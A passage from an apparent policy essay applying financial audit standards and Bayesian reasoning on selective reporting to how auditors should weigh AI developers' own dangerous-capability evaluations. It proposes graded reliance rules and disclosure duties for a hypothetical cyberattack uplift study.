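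Apollo wants outside assessors to examine intermediate checkpoints, training data and the developer's response to warning signs. To protect the developer's secrets, it suggests some assessments could start with the developer running a fixed set of tests itself, or with the assessor supplying grading prompts for the developer to use. An assessor that agreed to this would have designed part of the test without seeing it run, and should say so in its report.

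## How should the practice apply to a developer's tests of its own models?

Financial auditors have long had to decide how to treat evidence that a company produces about itself. International standards have separate rules for work by the company's internal auditors and statements by its managers.

Internal auditors are employees who check whether the company's own procedures are working. Suppose a retailer's internal auditors have examined 200 payments to suppliers and found that a manager approved every one. The IAASB's *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013) allows the external auditor to use this result in place of some of its own testing if the internal auditors are objective, competent and systematic in their work. If they fall short on any of these, the external auditor may not use their work, so great skill does not make up for a lack of objectivity.

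Even if the internal auditors qualify, the external auditor has to re-perform some of their work. It could look for the approvals on 20 of the 200 payments or, if it can't get those records, examine other payments of the same kind. It doesn't have to do this in every area, and the IAASB expects it to concentrate on areas where the internal auditors used the most judgment or where errors are most likely. It must also do more of the original work itself in those areas. The external auditor remains solely responsible for its opinion.

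*International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 580* (2018), the version of ISA 580 adopted by Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, requires auditors to ask managers to confirm in writing that they have provided all the relevant information and recorded every transaction. Auditors need this confirmation because the documents they have seen cannot show that no others exist. But the statement is not sufficient evidence by itself for anything it covers, and it does not reduce the testing auditors must do. If managers refuse to sign it, or the auditor seriously doubts their integrity, the auditor must disclaim an opinion on the accounts.

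### Which rule fits a self-run evaluation?

In the cyberattack case, the developer ran its own study of novices and reported in its system card that the model made no real difference to them. That claim resembles a manager's written statement. The participants' scores and transcripts are more like a company's books and records, which ISA 580 excludes from its definition of a written statement. A lead auditor that has read only the system card has seen the developer's claim but not the records behind it.

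The staff who ran the study resemble internal auditors only if they are separate enough from the rest of the company. The IAASB asks whether internal auditors can go directly to the board, whether they have other duties in the business, and whether anyone restricts what they tell the external auditor. People with managerial or operational duties ordinarily do not qualify, so a safety team that helps train the model and answers to the executive who sets the release date would not qualify either. The external auditor would have to treat the team's tests as one of the company's own controls and check whether that control worked.

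In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) describe a closer equivalent, an internal audit team that would report to the board and could examine whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect how a model really behaves. They suggest that the company's own audit chief could bring in outside specialists, which would make the work more credible while keeping some secrets in-house. However, the team would review the novice study rather than run it.

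For most self-run evaluations, ISA 580 is a better guide than ISA 610 to assessing the published claim. ISA 610 still provides a useful minimum, because an auditor who has to re-perform some of the work of objective internal auditors should re-perform at least as much of the work of people with a stake in the model's release.

### What selective reporting does

Re-performing a published test can show that the developer reported it correctly, but not that the developer published all its tests. The mathematical model in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023) likewise assumes that someone who runs experiments in private can prove each outcome but cannot prove that they have disclosed everything.

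In the earlier example, a sound test detects 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. One clean result therefore lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 5.3%.

Suppose the developer runs five independent tests, publishes one clean result if it gets any, and doesn't mention the other tests. Each test catches a dangerous model 80% of the time, so all five will catch it only 33% of the time (0.8⁵), and the developer has a 67% chance of getting a clean result to publish. Out of 10,000 models, about 1,345 of the 2,000 dangerous ones and nearly all of the 8,000 harmless ones would get a published clean result. The chance that a model with such a result is dangerous is therefore 1,345 in 9,345, or 14.4%.

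| Tests the developer ran | Chance that a dangerous model passes at least one | Chance of danger after one published clean result |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 36% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 49% | 10.9% |
| 5 | 67% | 14.4% |
| 10 | 89% | 18.2% |

The published result is genuine in every row. But if the developer's five tests gave one clean result and four alarms, an auditor who saw all five would put the chance of danger at 99.6%.

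If the auditor repeats the published test and gets another clean result, how much the repeat adds depends on why the model passed the first time. If the model could have passed by luck, the repeat is a fresh test and lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 14.4% to 3.6%. If it passed because the harness stops after twenty commands, the repeat would have come out clean regardless, and the chance stays at 14.4%. A developer that tries several designs and publishes the one that gave a clean result may well have picked one with such a flaw.

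Selective reporting also hurts honest developers. Suppose the auditor thinks it equally likely that the developer ran one test or five. A clean result then lowers the auditor's estimate of the chance of danger only to 10.3%, even if the developer ran just one. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) analyses a similar problem, in which someone runs one experiment in public and may then run more in private. If the audience is unsure enough how many more are possible, and hiding some results could benefit the experimenter, the experimenter can end up worse off than if they could promise to stop after the first.

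If the audience knows the maximum number of extra experiments an experimenter can run, the experimenter can prove that no results are missing by running them all and disclosing every outcome. In AI evaluation, an outside organisation could similarly hold the only copy of a set of test questions and record how many times the developer's models attempt them. The developer could still run other tests elsewhere.

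Drug companies provide an example of selective publication. *A test for reporting bias in trial networks* describes how Turner and colleagues compared published antidepressant trials with those registered at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Only 51 of the 74 registered trials had published results. The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 to be positive, and all but one of those 38 appeared in journals, according to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*. So 51% of the registered trials were positive, compared with 73% of the published ones. Turner and colleagues could discover this because the FDA had a list of the trials, whereas a reader of a system card usually has no list of the developer's tests.

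A duty to report would not solve the problem unless someone enforced it. Dai and colleagues cite a finding that companies and other sponsors submitted results on time for only 40.9% of the trials they had to report to the FDA in 2018 and 2019.

### Should a developer's clean results count?

One option is to exclude all of a developer's tests of its own models. Brundage and colleagues describe companies that assess themselves as "grading their own homework", and a developer that wants to release a model has an interest in a clean result. This rule is also easy to apply, because an auditor that depends on the developer for access or payment would not have to decide how far to trust it. A developer that wanted its evidence to count would have to let outsiders run the tests.

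Research on medical trials gives this position some support. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded by industry alone (92%), compared with 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80%). *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* cites a 2012 review in which industry-funded studies were 1.32 times as likely to report a positive outcome. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that a 2017 update covering more than 8,000 trials reached similar results.

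The industry-funded studies in the 2012 review did not score worse on risk of bias, so an auditor with a checklist of good methods might not notice anything wrong. One possible explanation for the difference in their results was that the researchers drew conclusions the data did not justify. An auditor can guard against that by getting the data and drawing its own conclusions. Companies may also fund more trials of drugs they already expect to work, which would produce some of the difference without any bias.

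The main drawback of a ban is that the developer often has the best evidence. It can test versions of the model that outsiders never see, it knows which prompts and tools bring out the model's abilities, and it can afford more computing power. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) found that companies' internal evaluations were more mature than independent ones at the time, but it still considered self-assessment unlikely to be sufficient.

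Outsiders may also depend on the developer when they run their own tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) argues that independent evaluators need to be free from undue influence, able to run and repeat their tests, and able to continue their work over time. In the twelve African evaluation projects it studied, evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computing power, funding or model access had partial independence at most. An auditor that rejects the developer's results but tests the model on the developer's servers, for as long as the developer allows, is still subject to the developer's influence.

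Better elicitation could make a developer's clean result more valuable than an outsider's, but selective reporting can cancel this advantage. Suppose the developer's test detects 95% of dangerous models instead of 80%, with the same rate of false alarms. If the developer ran only that test, a clean result lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to 1.4%. If it ran five such tests and published only a clean one, the chance is 5.4%, almost the same as after a single clean result from the 80% test.

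A second option is for the auditor to use the developer's results after re-performing a sample of the tests, as ISA 610 requires when external auditors use internal auditors' work. This would discourage developers from misreporting scores, as long as they did not know which tests the auditor would repeat. But auditors may struggle to get permission to repeat them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's safety framework only 25% for third-party replication, because OpenAI did not explicitly commit to letting outsiders replicate its evaluations.

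Sampling is also better at detecting false results than omitted ones. Dai and colleagues note that outright falsification is less common in the drug industry than hiding or delaying results, and that it typically brings harsher penalties. If AI developers behave similarly, an auditor that samples only published tests is checking for the less common problem.

The auditor could instead have the developer's staff run tests under its direction, as Apollo Research suggests for some assessments. Financial auditors call this "direct assistance". The IAASB allows it if the company agrees in writing not to interfere, but not for work that involves significant judgments. Australia's standard-setter went further and banned internal auditors from giving direct assistance, according to AUASB's *Agenda Item 6.4*. Under the IAASB's rule, the developer's staff might run a fixed set of hacking exercises,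 but they could not decide how hard to push the model or whether a partial break-in counted as a success.

A third option is to rely more on a developer's results if it provides good access and its past results have held up. This makes the best use of what the auditor knows. But a good record on coding benchmarks, like OpenAI's, is weak evidence that a developer's tests of dangerous capabilities are reliable, because the developer benefits from a low score on those tests.

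Developers' track records are also short. If an auditor has checked 20 of a developer's results and all were right, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. The developer may also have been careful with those 20 because little depended on them.

An auditor should give access much more weight than track record. It should also insist on a full list of the developer's tests before relying on any clean result, because good access to one test doesn't make up for not knowing about others.

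### Results that count against the developer

Suppose the system card had reported that the model helped novices complete twice as many hacking exercises. A developer that wants to release the model has little reason to invent such a result. If it ran five tests and would publish an alarming result only if it had no clean one, then publishing an alarming result would mean that the model had failed all five. The chance that the model was dangerous would then be above 99.9%, assuming the tests were independent.

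But developers can also benefit from reporting alarming results. A model that can break into networks may impress customers and investors. Warnings about danger can help a developer justify secrecy or argue for rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. A developer might also admit to a minor problem to make its clean results more believable, or report that its previous model was already dangerous so that the new one seems to add little risk.

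If a developer runs five tests and publishes any alarm, a harmless model has a 41% chance of triggering at least one. A published alarm therefore raises the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to only 37.9%. If the developer had run just one test, an alarm would have raised it to 66.7%.

When a developer raises an alarm about its own model, an auditor can get some idea of its motives from how the alarm affected its business. Gomez and colleagues note that some recent models crossed thresholds related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which triggered stronger protections under the developers' own policies. An alarm is more believable if it delays a release or forces the developer to pay for new safeguards than if it appears only in the developer's advertising.

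The developer's motive affects how readily the auditor should conclude that the model is dangerous. The auditor should still investigate, because even 37.9% is almost twice the starting estimate. An auditor that dismisses an alarm as marketing and calls the risk low needs evidence that the alarm was wrong.

### A graded rule for the cyberattack case

The lead auditor should ask the developer for a signed statement, like the one in ISA 580, before using any of the developer's results. In it, the developer would confirm that it has listed all its tests of the model's hacking ability, handed over the relevant records, and identified the checkpoint it will release.

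The treatment of each result then depends on what the auditor has been able to obtain:

| What the lead auditor has | Clean result | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The system card only | Cite as unvalidated | Report prominently, ask for the records, and do not call the risk low |
| The records of the published test, but no full list of tests | Adopt only the claim that this test had this result | Examine the runs and adopt the alarm if it is genuine |
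| The records, a list of tests that the auditor has checked, and a successful re-run of a sample | May adopt, but not as the only support for a conclusion about severe harm | Adopt if the re-run or the records confirm it |

The developer has so far refused to provide anything beyond the system card, citing the participants' privacy. The lead auditor should therefore cite the novice study as unvalidated and limit its own conclusions to attacks the model carries out alone. It should also state at the top of the report that it has reached no conclusion on whether the model could help a novice, which was the question it set out to answer.

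Suppose the developer then removes the participants' names and hands over their scores and transcripts. The auditor recalculates the averages, regrades the attempts and finds no mistakes. It can now adopt the claim that novices in this study did no better with the model. It still can't conclude from the study that the model gives novices little help, because the auditor doesn't know whether the developer ran other studies with different results.

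The developer next provides its list of tests, which includes a pilot study that it abandoned after novices with the model did much better than those without it. The developer says the exercises were too easy. If both studies were sound, one alarm and one clean result would raise the chance of danger from 20% to 30.8%. The developer may be right about the exercises, so the auditor should examine them and the pilot's transcripts. But until the auditor has good evidence that the pilot was faulty, it should not conclude that the risk of novices using the model to harm people is low.

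If the list had shown no other studies, the auditor would still need to check that it was complete. It could compare the list with the developer's computing records and separately interview the people who run the tests. It could then regrade a random sample of the attempts and have ten new novices do the same exercises. Ten would be too few to reproduce the result, but they might show that the software was confusing or that the instructions discouraged people from using the model properly.

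If all this went well, the auditor could adopt the study and take responsibility for it. It should still seek substantial evidence about novices from a test the developer did not run. The IAASB says an external auditor is unlikely to be able to rely on internal auditors' work alone unless the risk of error is low, and here an error could leave hospitals or power companies exposed. Without that evidence, the auditor should report that the developer's study appears sound and withhold a conclusion about the risk from the released model.

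This rule will sometimes lead an auditor to withhold a conclusion about a harmless model. The developer can usually avoid that by providing its records or letting an outsider run a test. If neither is possible before the release date, the auditor can give a regulator a separate best guess and state how likely it assumed a hidden test to be.

### What the developer should disclose

A self-run evaluation calls for more disclosure than the source, date, model version and checks that should accompany any unvalidated finding. The developer should also give the auditor:

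- Every test it ran of the same capability, including unpublished ones, with the number of runs and the results.
- Any test it abandoned, with the date, the reason and the results up to that point.
- When it chose how to score the test and when to stop, and whether it had already seen any results.
- What changed between the tested checkpoint and the released model, including any further training or new safeguards, and which tests it repeated afterwards.
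- How much effort it put into drawing out the model's abilities, and how this compares with its effort on the coding benchmarks it advertises.
- Who ran and graded the test, whom they report to, and whether their pay depends on the release.

A full list of tests could be very long, because a developer may run the same automated test on hundreds of checkpoints during training. The developer could combine these runs into one entry with the number of runs, the range of scores and a link to the records. Tests with human participants and tests that changed a decision about the model should each have their own entry. The auditor should be able to examine the individual runs in any combined entry, because otherwise a developer could hide an alarming run there.

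The developer doesn't have to publish the whole list. In comments to NTIA, an industry group warned that forcing companies to publish their internal assessments would lead them to examine themselves less thoroughly. The argument is self-interested but plausible. The developer could give the full list to the auditor in confidence, and the auditor could publish a summary such as "The developer ran seven tests of this capability, two of which raised concerns." The auditor should also explain how it checked the number.

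The signed statement should be dated as close as possible to the auditor's report, as it is under ISA 580. Otherwise, a developer could sign in May, get an alarming result in June and let the auditor publish in July without knowing about it.

### When the developer writes the report

In a system card, the developer draws conclusions, usually from its own tests. It might conclude, for example, that a model gives novices little help with cyberattacks. If that conclusion would have no support without the developer's novice study, the developer has adopted the study, even if it calls the results preliminary or warns that nobody else has checked them.

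A lead auditor can explain a gap by saying that the developer would not provide its records, but the developer has no such excuse for its own tests. If it doubts the result of its novice study, it has to find out what went wrong, run another study, or admit that it doesn't know how much the model helps novices and consider that when deciding whether to release the model.

The developer can still tell readers exactly what its conclusion depends on. For the novice study, it might write:

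We conclude that the model gives novices little help with the hacking exercises we tested. This conclusion depends on one study, which we designed, ran and graded ourselves. Nobody outside the company has repeated it or seen the participants' scores. We abandoned an earlier pilot study because we thought its exercises were too easy. Novices with access to the model did better in that pilot, and we report its results below. We ran both studies on an earlier checkpoint, then trained the model further before release without repeating either study.

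This would show readers that the evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Some might decide that the developer should not have drawn that conclusion, which they could not judge from "We found no significant uplift" alone.

A developer could also have a second team repeat the study. That would probably catch some software bugs and grading mistakes, but both teams would work for a company that wants to release the model. The developer should call this an internal re-run and be careful with the term "third party". *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2026) defines third parties as people outside the team that designs, develops and deploys a system. Taken literally, this could include another department of the same company, although the framework is meant for outsiders.

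A developer can mention a few of its own test results and leave them out of its conclusions, such as those from an early trial of a new testing method that it does not yet trust. It can't leave out a result that raises an alarm, or a study of last year's model that is its reason for not testing the new one. If it relies on an old study, it should say so in the system card and explain why it thinks the result still applies.
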